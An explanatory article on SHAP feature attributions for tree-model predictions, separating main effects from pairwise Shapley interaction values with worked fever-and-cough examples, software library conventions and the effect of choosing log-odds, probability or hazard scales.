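# Main effects and pairwise interactions in explanations of tree-model predictions

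## Why one number per feature can hide how a prediction was made

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a set of features, such as a patient's age, sex and blood pressure, and returns a number, such as a risk of death. An attribution method divides the difference between that number and the model's average prediction among the features, showing, for example, how much age raised the prediction and how much blood pressure lowered it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced one widely used method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP gives each feature one number, which combines the feature's effect on its own with its interactions with other features. For models made of decision trees, an exact method separates these numbers into a main effect for each feature and an interaction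 term for each pair of features.

### Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests arranged in branches. In a medical model, the first test might be for fever. Patients with a fever go down one branch to a second test, perhaps for a cough, while everyone else goes down the other. Each path ends in a leaf, and the number in that leaf is the tree's prediction for every patient who reaches it. Tests on continuous measurements use a threshold, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140.

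A single tree is seldom accurate enough, so practitioners train many and combine them into a tree ensemble. The ensemble's prediction is the sum of the scores in the leaves that a case reaches, one leaf per tree, as described in *Introduction to Boosted Trees* from XGBoost, a popular software library for training such models. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees both predict this way, except that a forest divides the sum by the number of trees. A forest trains its trees separately on random samples of the data, while boosting adds trees one after another, each meant to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. *Ensemble Decision Tree Models*, a university textbook chapter, dates the single decision tree to the early 1960s, Leo Breiman's random forest to 2001 and the paper on XGBoost to 2016. Tree ensembles are still widely used for classification and regression, as *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*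 (2026) notes.

Combining trees makes a model harder to interpret. With a single tree, a reader can follow a patient's path and see which tests mattered. The mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) has 6,765 trees, so each prediction combines 6,765 paths, too many for a person to make sense of.

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, for example by ranking features by how much accuracy the model loses when someone shuffles each feature's values. A local explanation describes one prediction for one person. A feature's importance can differ between the two. In the mortality model, blood protein has little importance overall but a very large effect for a few individuals. A doctor treating one of those individuals needs a local explanation, which SHAP values provide.

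### What it means for two features to interact

Two features interact in a model when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, illustrates this with two small models of house prices.

| Location and size | Price, no interaction | Price, with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| bad, small | 150,000 | 150,000 |
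| bad, big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| good, small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| good, big | 300,000 | 400,000 |

In the middle column, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either location, and a good location adds 50,000 for either size. A starting price, one size effect and one location effect reproduce all four predictions. In the right-hand column, size adds 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one, so one size effect and one location effect are not enough. Reproducing this column requires a further term of 100,000 that applies only to big houses in a good location.

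Trees capture interactions easily. A test low on a branch applies only to the cases that the tests above it send there, so a cough may matter only on the fever branch. If each tree in an ensemble contains just one test, the summed score has no interactions, because each term depends on a single feature. Interaction here is a property of the fitted model. Fever and cough might interact in the model but not in the disease, or the reverse.

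### The value function and the Shapley value

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something jointly might divide it. Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule for dividing it in 1953, and Hart (2008), in the dictionary entry *Shapley Value*, describes the rule as a central solution concept of the field. When SHAP explains a prediction, the features are the players, and they divide the difference between that prediction and the average prediction.

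Shapley's rule requires the amount that every possible group of players would earn. In SHAP, the value function v supplies these amounts. For any set S of features, v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known for this patient. It equals the average prediction when no features are known and the patient's own prediction when all of them are. There are several rules for what to substitute for the unknown features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. The usual rules give the same results when the features are independent, as they are in the following example.

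Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) use a very small tree in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. It predicts a risk of 80 for a patient who has both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. A quarter of patients have both symptoms, a quarter have only a fever, a quarter have only a cough and a quarter have neither. For a patient with both, the value function is:

- with nothing known, v = 20, the average of 80, 0, 0 and 0;
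- with only the fever known, v = 40, because half of the patients with a fever also have a cough;
- with only the cough known, v = 40, for the same reason;
- with both known, v = 80.

Together, the fever and the cough raise the expected output from 20 to 80, so 60 points of risk must be divided between them. If the fever is revealed first, it raises the output from 20 to 40 and the cough then raises it from 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. If the cough is revealed first, the credits swap. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so each symptom gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30.

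With M features in all, the general formula for feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins the features already known. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two such sets, the empty one and the one holding the other feature, and each has weight 1/2.

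The average prediction plus all the φ_i always equals the model's output for this patient, here 20 + 30 + 30 = 80. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It holds because the steps in any single ordering add up to the difference between v with everything known and v with nothing known, so the averages over orderings add up to the same difference.

Using only one order, instead of averaging over all orders, can reduce a feature's credit even when the model relies on it more. An earlier method for trees, by Ando Saabas, follows the order of the tests in the tree. With fever tested first, it gives fever 20 and cough 40. Lundberg and colleagues then change the model so that a cough adds 10 points of its own. The prediction becomes 90 with both symptoms, 10 with cough alone and 0 otherwise, and the cough test moves to the top of the tree. Although the new model relies on cough more,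 Saabas's method cuts cough's credit from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. Saabas's method therefore violates what Lundberg and Lee call consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if its contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is known. They show that, for a fixed value function, only the Shapley value satisfies consistency, local accuracy and the milder condition that a missing feature gets no credit.

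For the 2018 paper, researchers tested whether people divide credit this way. They recruited 34 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, without selecting them for knowledge of machine learning. They showed them the fever-and-cough tree, told them that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80 when both symptoms were found, and asked them to divide the 60 points. An equal split was the most common answer. A smaller group gave more points to fever, the first test in the tree, and an even smaller group gave more to cough. The result supports 30 and 30 as a fair division if points can be assigned only to the individual symptoms.

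### A second idea from game theory

Game theorists had already noticed that one value per player leaves out how players interact. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006), in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, start with two players who complement each other, earning little alone and a great deal together. Players who earn less together than the sum of what each earns alone are partly redundant, and players who earn exactly that sum have independent roles. In the fever-and-cough tree, either symptom alone raises the expected risk by 20 points and the two together raise it by 60, so 20 of those points are added only when both symptoms are present.

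With more players, the comparison must include what happens when the two join others, so an interaction index averages it over all the groups they could join. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, Guillermo Owen was probably the first to define such an index, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch extended it from pairs to larger groups. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, then showed which set of conditions only this index satisfies. These include linearity, which means that the index for a sum of games is the sum of their indices, and symmetry, which means that the players' names make no difference. Their proof also needed a recursive condition. Fujimoto and colleagues considered it technical and tailored to the result, and replaced it with a more natural condition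 about partnerships, which are groups whose members contribute nothing until all of them are present. At that time, the index was mainly used for decisions that weigh several criteria.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee extended the index to tree ensembles in 2018 under the name SHAP interaction values, and gave a fast, exact way to compute them. Because an ensemble is a sum of trees and the values are linear, they can be computed for each tree and then added. *Explainable AI for Trees*, whose journal version appeared in 2020, applied the method to medical data. In that paper, Lundberg and colleagues justified the method by noting that an explanation with one number per feature is simple, but on its own doesn't separate main effects from interactions.

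### The same fever, two different numbers

The loss shows up with a second patient, who has a fever but no cough and a predicted risk of 0. With nothing known, v is still 20, and with only the fever known it is still 40. Once the absence of a cough is known, v is 0, whether or not the fever is known. The fever adds 20 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 10. The missing cough subtracts 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −30. The starting value and the two SHAP values again add up to the prediction: 20 + 10 − 30 = 0. The same arithmetic gives the SHAP values for the other two patients.

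| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever and cough | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| fever, no cough | 0 | 10 | −30 |
| cough, no fever | 0 | −30 | 10 |
| neither | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The model and the fever are the same for the first two patients, but fever's number drops from 30 to 10 because the second patient has no cough. Even the 10 is odd, since without a cough the predicted risk is 0 with or without the fever. Those 10 points come entirely from the ordering in which the fever is revealed before whether there is a cough.

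The arithmetic is correct, and people's judgements show the same pattern. In a second study, for *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to explain a "sickness score". In one version, fever and cough added 2 points each, with 6 more when both were present. Measured against healthy people, the SHAP value of the cough is 2 for a patient who has only a cough and 5 for a patient who has both symptoms, because the cough receives half of the extra 6 points. The participants' consensus matched the Shapley-based methods in this case and all the others tested. But participants had to enter points for each symptom on the form, so anyone who thought the 6 points belonged to the combination could not record that.

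A reader of the finished explanation has less information than those participants, who could see the model. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that users of additive explanations may conclude that the model judged each feature independently. That conclusion would be wrong for the first patient in the table, and a reader could not discover the error from the numbers. Suppose that at another clinic a quarter of patients have a fever and a quarter have a cough, independently of each other, and that the model there starts at 0 and adds 40 points for each symptom. Its average prediction is 20. A patient with both symptoms gets a prediction of 80, with 30 points for the fever and 30 for the cough, as before. In this model the fever contributes 30 in either order, and it still contributes 30 when the cough is absent. In the original tree the 30 is an average of 20 and 40. Someone who has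 only the line 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 cannot tell which model produced it, or whether the same patient without the cough would have a predicted risk of 40 or of 0.

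## Splitting a prediction into main effects and pair interactions

The expected outputs used to compute the SHAP values show whether the fever and the cough acted separately or together, which the SHAP values alone (30 and 30) do not. In the fever-and-cough tree, learning of the fever adds 20 points to the expected output if the cough is unknown and 40 if it is known. The 20-point difference is the interaction. In the other clinic's model, the fever adds 30 points either way, so the interaction is 0.

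### The pair interaction

Write S+i for a set S of known features with feature i added. For features i and j, the comparison is then

[v(S+ij) − v(S+j)] − [v(S+i) − v(S)] = v(S+ij) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S).

The first bracket is the change from learning i when j is known, and the second is the change from learning i when j is unknown. The right-hand side is the difference between these two changes, called a second difference. It stays the same if i and j are swapped, so the fever changes the effect of the cough by exactly as much as the cough changes the effect of the fever.

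In a model with more than two features, the second difference may vary with S. Fever and cough might interact more strongly once the patient's age is known. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages over every set S that contains neither i nor j:

I_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × [ v(S+ij) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S) ].

The weights come from treating i and j as one item, which leaves M − 1 items to put in order. The weight of S is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before the pair. With two features, the only possible S is the empty set, which has weight 1. With four features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each set containing one of the other two features has weight 1/6, and the set containing both has weight 1/3. The weights add up to 1, and each size of S gets the same total weight.

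These are also the ordinary Shapley weights for a problem with M − 1 features, so the index equals the SHAP value of i among the remaining features with j known throughout, minus its SHAP value with j unknown throughout. For the fever, this is 40 − 20 = 20. Lundberg and colleagues used this difference to compute interactions with their existing SHAP algorithm, running it once with j fixed as present and once with j fixed as absent.

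Their paper describes the SHAP interaction value as this difference, and so does *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues, 2021). However, the formulas in both papers have an extra 2 in the denominator, so the SHAP interaction value Φ_ij is half the difference, here 10. The full difference is the whole pair interaction I_ij.

### Main effects and the matrix

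Each half goes into its own cell of a matrix with one row and one column per feature, so Φ_ij = Φ_ji = I_ij/2. The main effect of feature i goes on the diagonal, and it is what remains of the SHAP value after subtracting the feature's halves of all its interactions:

Φ_ii = φ_i − Σ_{j≠i} Φ_ij.

For the patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a SHAP value of 30. Subtracting its half of the interaction effect, which is 10, leaves a main effect of 20.

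| | Fever | Cough | Row total (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The four cells add up to 60, the rise from the average of 20 to the prediction of 80. The other clinic's model has the same row totals, but its two diagonal cells are each 30 and the other two are 0. The two models therefore have different matrices for this patient, even though their SHAP values are identical.

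For the patient with a fever and no cough, the second difference is 0 − 40 − 0 + 20 = −20, so each half is −10. The fever's SHAP value is 10, so its main effect is 10 − (−10) = 20, the same as for the first patient. Its SHAP value drops from 30 to 10 only because its half of the interaction changes from +10 to −10. The table below gives the whole pair interaction for all four kinds of patient.

| Patient | Main effect of fever | Main effect of cough | Pair interaction | Prediction minus average |
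|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever and cough | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| fever, no cough | 20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| cough, no fever | −20 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| neither | −20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

To see why the fever's main effect does not depend on the cough, suppose the fever adds *a* points if it comes first and *b* points if it comes second. Its SHAP value is (*a* + *b*)/2 and its half of the interaction is (*b* − *a*)/2. The main effect is the first minus the second, which is *a*. With two features, then, a feature's main effect is the change in expected output from learning that feature when nothing else is known. This also holds in larger models, provided that no three features interact.

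In the last row, a patient with neither symptom has a positive interaction. Learning either that there is no fever or that there is no cough lowers the expected risk from 20 to 0. Together, the two main effects would put the prediction at −20, and the interaction brings it back to 0. A pair interaction is positive whenever the prediction is higher than the main effects alone would make it, even if the two features are not harmful ones reinforcing each other.

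The second version of the tree adds 10 points of risk for a cough. The expected output becomes 25 with nothing known, 45 with the fever known, 50 with the cough known and 90 with both. The interaction is still 90 − 45 − 50 + 25 = 20. The SHAP values are 30 for the fever and 35 for the cough, so the fever's main effect stays at 20 and the cough's rises from 20 to 25. The cough's main effect rises by only 5 points because half of all patients have a cough, so the average already includes the other 5. The interaction is unchanged because the added term depends only on the cough. It adds 10 to both outputs where the cough is known and 5 to both where it is unknown, so its contribution to the interaction is 10 − 5 − 10 + 5 = 0.

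Three rules hold for every such matrix, whatever the model:

- it is symmetric;
- each row adds up to that feature's SHAP value;
- all the cells together add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The second rule is true by construction, since the main effect is a remainder, and the third follows from it because SHAP values have the same total. All three rules apply to a single prediction. Ittner and colleagues point out that, across many patients, a feature's main effects may be correlated with its interaction values. The variation between patients then does not divide cleanly into a part due to main effects and a part due to interactions.

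The split can considerably change the explanation of a real prediction. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli et al., 2024) explains one prediction from a model of Californian house prices. Longitude had a large SHAP value, which the paper relates to distance from the ocean, and latitude had a positive one. Separating the interactions showed that most of latitude's contribution came from its interaction with longitude, so the model was using the house's exact location rather than latitude alone.

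### The conditions behind the index

Other averages of the second difference are possible, so the choice of weights needs a justification. Grabisch and Roubens gave one in the form of axioms, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, restate for machine learning. Applied to pairs, they are:

- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its interactions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
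- Symmetry: if two features always change the expected output by the same amount, they have the same interaction with any third feature.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the expected output has no interaction with any other.
- Recursion: the interaction of i and j is the value of i with j present minus the value of i with j absent.

The first three axioms allow many weightings. Recursion narrows the choice by extending the rule for single features to pairs. If that rule is the Shapley value, the only pair index left is the one above. A different rule for single features leads to a different pair index. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights every set S equally, and so does the pair index that recursion derives from it. With four features, each of the four possible sets would have weight 1/4 instead of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

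Tsai and colleagues, like Fujimoto and colleagues, find recursion less natural than the other axioms. They add that requiring it gives a unique answer but may rule out other desirable properties. The objection seems stronger for large groups of features than for pairs. Under recursion, the interaction between two features is the change in one feature's credit when the other becomes known, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "interaction".

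Fujimoto and colleagues replace recursion with a condition that requires the interaction among the members of a partnership to equal the value the group would receive as a single player. Suppose the expected output rises by 60 points only when both fever and cough are known, and neither changes it alone. A single player standing for both would receive all 60 points, so the pair interaction must be 60. Each symptom's SHAP value is 30, and each main effect is 0.

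A more practical difficulty is that the index does not satisfy efficiency, the requirement that an explanation's terms add up to the prediction minus the average. The SHAP values already add up to this difference, so adding the pair interactions to them makes the total too large. In the fever-and-cough tree, the total is 30 + 30 + 20 = 80, but the prediction is only 60 points above the average. Replacing the SHAP values with main effects gives the correct total, 20 + 20 + 20 = 60.

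*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) extends this correction to larger groups of features under the name n-Shapley values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) counts the interaction values of Lundberg and colleagues among them. Some other indices impose efficiency from the start, and they give the same values as this index unless three or more features interact.

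### Why each feature gets half

The second difference gives an interaction of 20 points, but the model doesn't assign those points to the fever or the cough. A patient missing just one of the symptoms would lose all 20, so crediting them all to the fever is as justified as crediting them all to the cough.

Dividing the 20-point interaction between the two symptoms requires a rule from outside the model. Saabas's method reveals the fever first in this tree, so it gives the entire interaction to the cough, while the reverse order would give it to the fever. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each symptom gets 10 points. Averaging is a reasonable convention when there is no reason to prefer one order, but a clinic that always takes a patient's temperature before asking about a cough might have a reason to use only that order.

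SHAP values divide the interaction equally between the two features, so an analyst who has chosen the Shapley value must subtract half of the interaction from each feature's SHAP value to remove it completely. Suppose the analyst instead subtracted three quarters of the interaction from the fever's SHAP value and one quarter from the cough's. The terms for the first patient would still add up to 60, but the fever's main effect would be 30 − 15 = 15 for a patient with a cough and 10 + 15 = 25 for a patient without one, so it would still depend on the cough.

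Splitting the pair's interaction of 20 equally between two cells makes each row add up to its feature's SHAP value, but a single entry of 20 would hold the same information. The 10 in the fever's row is half of the pair's interaction, not a separate effect of the fever.

### Halves and wholes in software

Software libraries differ on this layout, which makes it easy to report an interaction at half or twice its size. The output for the patient with both symptoms would be:

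| Library and setting | Fever | Cough | Fever–cough interaction | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shap | 20 | 20 | 10 in each of two cells | 20, stored separately |
| XGBoost | 20 | 20 | 10 in each of two cells | 20, in an extra corner cell |
| shapiq, default | 20 | 20 | 20, stored once | 20, stored separately |
| shapiq, index set to SII | 30 | 30 | 20, stored once | 20, stored separately |

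According to the documentation for shap, the Python implementation of SHAP, each row of the interaction matrix adds up to one feature's SHAP value, and the whole matrix adds up to the prediction minus the expected value. Each off-diagonal cell must therefore hold half of the interaction between its two features.

A worked example in the SHAP documentation trains a tree on 2,000 simulated cases to reproduce 2x₀ − 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂, where the features are independent and each equals about 0.5 or −0.5. In the first case all three features are 0.5, so the product term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The matrix splits this equally, with 0.25 in each of the two cells that pair x₁ with x₂. Feature x₂ has a main effect of 0, so its SHAP value of 0.25 comes entirely from the interaction.

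XGBoost can compute the matrix itself. Its *Python API Reference* gives the same rule for the rows, so each off-diagonal cell again holds half of a pair's interaction. The matrix has an extra row and column for the bias term, which is the average output. Its cells therefore add up to the model's full raw output, here 80, rather than the difference from the average. Code written for shap's matrix may go wrong if it treats XGBoost's last row as a feature.

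The library shapiq, which computes Shapley interactions for groups of any size, stores one value for each pair. By default, its tree algorithm computes values for single features and pairs using k-SII, another name for the n-Shapley correction. The single-feature terms are therefore main effects, and the pair terms are whole interactions. With the index set to SII, the pair terms are the same, but the single-feature terms are ordinary SHAP values, and the total overshoots.

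The factor of two matters most when comparing an interaction with a main effect. In this tree the interaction is as large as either main effect. A reader who takes one cell of shap's matrix for the whole interaction would think it half its actual size, and one who doubles shapiq's value would think it twice its actual size. A reader can catch either mistake by adding up the terms, which would total 50 or 80, respectively, instead of 60.

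### When the model multiplies two features

The simplest interaction is a product, c·x_i·x_j, where c is a constant. Its pair interaction has a short formula when the features are independent. Write m_i and m_j for the average values of the two features in the reference population, the group of people that supplies the average prediction. The product term then contributes the following to the expected output:

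- c·m_i·m_j when neither feature is known;
- c·x_i·m_j when only i is known;
- c·m_i·x_j when only j is known;
- c·x_i·x_j when both are known.

The second difference is

c(x_i·x_j − x_i·m_j − m_i·x_j + m_i·m_j) = c(x_i − m_i)(x_j − m_j).

Knowing other features does not change any of the four amounts, so averaging over S leaves the expression unchanged, and the pair interaction is I_ij = c(x_i − m_i)(x_j − m_j). The product also gives each feature a main effect, which for feature i is the change from learning x_i alone, c·m_j(x_i − m_i).

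The fever-and-cough tree is a product of this kind. If 1 stands for having a symptom and 0 for not having it, the predicted risk is 80 × fever × cough, and fever and cough both average 1/2. The pair interaction is 80 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 20 for a patient with both symptoms, 80 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = 20 for a patient with neither, and 80 × 1/2 × (−1/2) = −20 for a patient with only one.

If each symptom occurred independently in only a tenth of the population, the same rule would give a patient with both symptoms an interaction of 80 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 64.8 and main effects of 7.2 each. The model would still predict 80 for this patient, but the interaction would account for 82% of the difference between that prediction and the average, compared with a third in the original population.

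The sign can also change. Suppose a model's score includes the term 0.01 × age × systolic blood pressure, and a patient is 70 years old with a pressure of 150. The table compares this patient with two reference populations, treating age and blood pressure as independent in each.

| | Average age 50, average pressure 130 | Average age 80, average pressure 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the product term | 65 | 112 |
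| Main effect of age | 26 | −14 |
| Main effect of blood pressure | 10 | 8 |
| Pair interaction | 4 | −1 |
| Patient's product term | 105 | 105 |

The constant is positive in both columns, so in this model a rise in blood pressure always adds more to the score of an older patient than a younger one. The pair interaction is positive when the patient is above average on both features or below average on both, and negative otherwise. This patient is above the first population's average on both features, so the interaction is positive. In the second population, the patient's blood pressure is above average but their age is below it, so the interaction is negative. A patient aged 70 with a pressure of 110 would have an interaction of −4 in the first population.

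*Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (Van de Wiel, Amestoy and Hoogland, 2023) derives a formula for exact SHAP values in regressions that contain such products, and the formula includes the same factor of one half. The paper applies it to models of cholesterol, using data from a cohort of 21,570 people, and separates the part of each SHAP value that comes from interactions. For most features, the main effect was larger on average than the interaction part, but for body mass index it was not.

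They also warn that a feature's own coefficient in such a regression describes its effect only for someone who is average on every other feature. Even if that coefficient is zero, the feature could still affect other people.

Their derivation also shows why the short formula needs independent features. They let unknown features vary independently of the known ones, but keep any correlation among the unknown features. When neither x_i nor x_j is known, the expected product is m_i·m_j plus the covariance of the two features, which measures how much they vary together. The pair interaction becomes c[(x_i − m_i)(x_j − m_j) + covariance]. If older people in the reference population tend to have higher blood pressure, a patient who is average on both features still has a positive interaction.

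## Choosing the output scale: log-odds, probability or hazard

A pairwise interaction comes from subtracting expected outputs, so it depends on the scale of those outputs. Two features have no interaction when their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. This can be true on one scale but not on another, so changing the scale can create an interaction, remove it or reverse its sign, even though the model and its predictions stay the same.

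Most boosted classifiers add up their trees in log-odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. A risk of 20%, for example, has odds of 0.25. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The model converts its total score s to a probability using 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%.

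### Two factors that each triple the odds

Suppose a model uses two yes-or-no risk factors, and each triples the odds of a disease whether or not the patient has the other. In log-odds, each factor adds ln 3, or about 1.10, and the two together add about 2.20, so the interaction is 0.

If a patient with neither factor has a risk of 1%, the odds are 1/99. Either factor alone raises the odds to 3/99, a risk of 2.94%, and both together raise them to 9/99, a risk of 8.33%. On the probability scale, the second difference is 8.33 − 2.94 − 2.94 + 1 = 3.45 percentage points. This value depends on the starting risk.

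| Risk with neither factor | Risk with one | Risk with both | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.94% | 8.33% | 0 | +3.45 points |
| 25% | 50% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 0 | −10 points |

When the starting risk is low, the curve gets steeper as the score rises, so the second factor adds more percentage points than the first, but when the starting risk is high, the curve flattens and the second factor adds fewer. For two factors of this strength, the interaction changes from positive to negative as the starting risk rises past 25%.

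The table compares patients with neither, one or both factors, but the pair interaction in a SHAP matrix also depends on the reference population. Suppose half of that population has each factor, independently of the other. Any model of two yes-or-no features is the sum of a constant, an effect for each feature and a product term whose coefficient is the second difference, so the rule for products applies. For a patient with both factors, the pair interaction is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the second difference in the table.

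| Patient with both factors | Log-odds, any starting risk | Probability, starting from 1% | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of each factor | 0.55 | 1.83 points | 10 points |
| Pair interaction | 0 | 0.86 points | −2.5 points |
| Prediction minus average | 1.10 | 4.53 points | 17.5 points |

In a larger model, the patient's other features determine the starting risk. If age also adds to the log-odds, the same two factors may have a positive interaction in probability for a young patient and a negative one for an old patient. This can happen even if no tree combines the factors with each other or with age.

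SHAP values also depend on the output scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives them for logit and probit models, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability, using two independent, normally distributed features. On the scale of the weighted sum, each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature's distance from its average. On the probability scale, it also depends on the other feature's value and on how widely both features vary.

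A feature at its average value can have a nonzero SHAP value on the probability scale. If their probit model has an intercept of 1 and the features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, a person who is average on both has a predicted probability of 84.1%, while the average prediction is 65.8%. Their formulas attribute 13.5 of the 18.3 percentage points of difference to the first feature and 4.8 to the second, although both SHAP values are 0 on the probit scale. The probability curve is flattening in this region, so uncertainty about a feature lowers the expected probability, and learning that the feature is average raises it again.

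Kumar and Chandran also consider a yes-or-no decision based on a prediction. Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose risk is above 5%. In the 1% example, only patients with both factors qualify, so the decision has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 2%, one factor is enough, and the interaction becomes 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

### Hazards

Models of survival time often add up their trees' outputs in log-hazard, as the mortality model with 6,765 trees does. The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it. If two factors each triple the hazard and together multiply it by nine, they have no interaction in log-hazard, but their interaction in hazard is 4 times the starting hazard (9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4), which is always positive.

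The risk of having the event within, say, ten years is on a third scale. Multiplying the hazard by k throughout the period raises the probability of avoiding the event to the power k. If each of two factors triples the hazard, a starting risk of 1% becomes 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% with one factor and 1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.65% with both, an interaction of +3.71 points. A starting risk of 50% becomes 87.5% and then 99.8%, an interaction of −25.2 points. Many of these models estimate only relative hazards, so an analyst needs a separate estimate of the starting risk to calculate an interaction in absolute risk.

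### Additive and multiplicative interaction

Epidemiologists have long had to choose between these scales. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) defines additive interaction as the second difference of the risks under the four combinations of two exposures. Multiplicative interaction is the risk ratio for both exposures together divided by the product of their separate risk ratios, and a value of 1 means no interaction. If odds ratios are used instead, the logarithm of the result is the second difference in log-odds.

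Their main example uses data on lung cancer from a 1986 study.

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

The additive interaction is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = +2.99 points. The multiplicative interaction is 0.78 with risk ratios and 0.80 with odds ratios, both negative because they are below 1. A tree model that reproduced these four risks exactly would have a positive interaction between smoking and asbestos in probability but a negative one, about −0.22, in log-odds.

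If both exposures affect the risk, they must interact on at least one of the additive and risk-ratio scales. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is of little interest, because it means only that both exposures have an effect. The rule does not hold when odds ratios replace risk ratios. In the example that starts from 25%, the factors do not interact in probability or log-odds. They interact only in risk ratios, because each factor doubles the risk but the two together triple it instead of quadrupling it.

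If a factor raises the risk in one group and lowers it in another, the interaction is present on every scale, because log-odds, probabilities and risk ratios all preserve the order of two risks. Epidemiologists call this a crossover or qualitative interaction. In a breast cancer trial that the tutorial describes, patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better on the treatment without tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it.

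### Which scale to use

The case for absolute risk is stronger when the decisions are about patients. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in people with another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no multiplicative interaction, but 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second. If the drug raised the chance of a cure in the second group to 9% instead of 10%, the ratio would be higher in the first group, but the doses would still cure more people in the second. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the 2007 STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for observational studies, on a "consensus" that the additive scale is more appropriate for clinical and public health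 decisions.

The figures in the drug example are assumed to be treatment effects, which a risk model's predictions do not establish. A large interaction in probability shows that two features together raise a patient's predicted risk. A doctor would need other evidence to conclude that treating one of them would help this patient more than others.

Log-odds are more useful for checking what the trees have learned. If each tree in a boosted classifier tests only one feature, the model has no interactions in log-odds, and any non-zero interaction term is a calculation error. In probability, the same model has interactions that come entirely from converting log-odds to probabilities. A developer who looked only at probabilities could not easily tell these from interactions in the trees.

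*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) gives an example with another logarithmic scale. Its model predicts the cost of workers' compensation claims from synthetic data, using 484 trees with one test each, whose outputs sum to the logarithm of the expected cost. Being female adds about 0.32 to this sum for every claimant, which multiplies the expected cost by about 1.38. This adds about $380 to a claim of $1,000 and about $3,800 to a claim of $10,000, so the effect is constant on the log scale, but in dollars sex interacts with everything else that affects the cost.

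Another argument for ratios is that treatment effects may vary less on that scale. VanderWeele and Knol cite a comparison of 125 meta-analyses in which results differed significantly between trials in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that this gap may partly reflect differences in statistical power. If odds ratios do tend to be constant, a departure from a constant odds ratio is more informative than a departure from a constant risk difference.

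Log-odds have the drawback of giving great weight to changes in very small risks. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 91%, so a large interaction term may have almost no practical importance for a low-risk patient.

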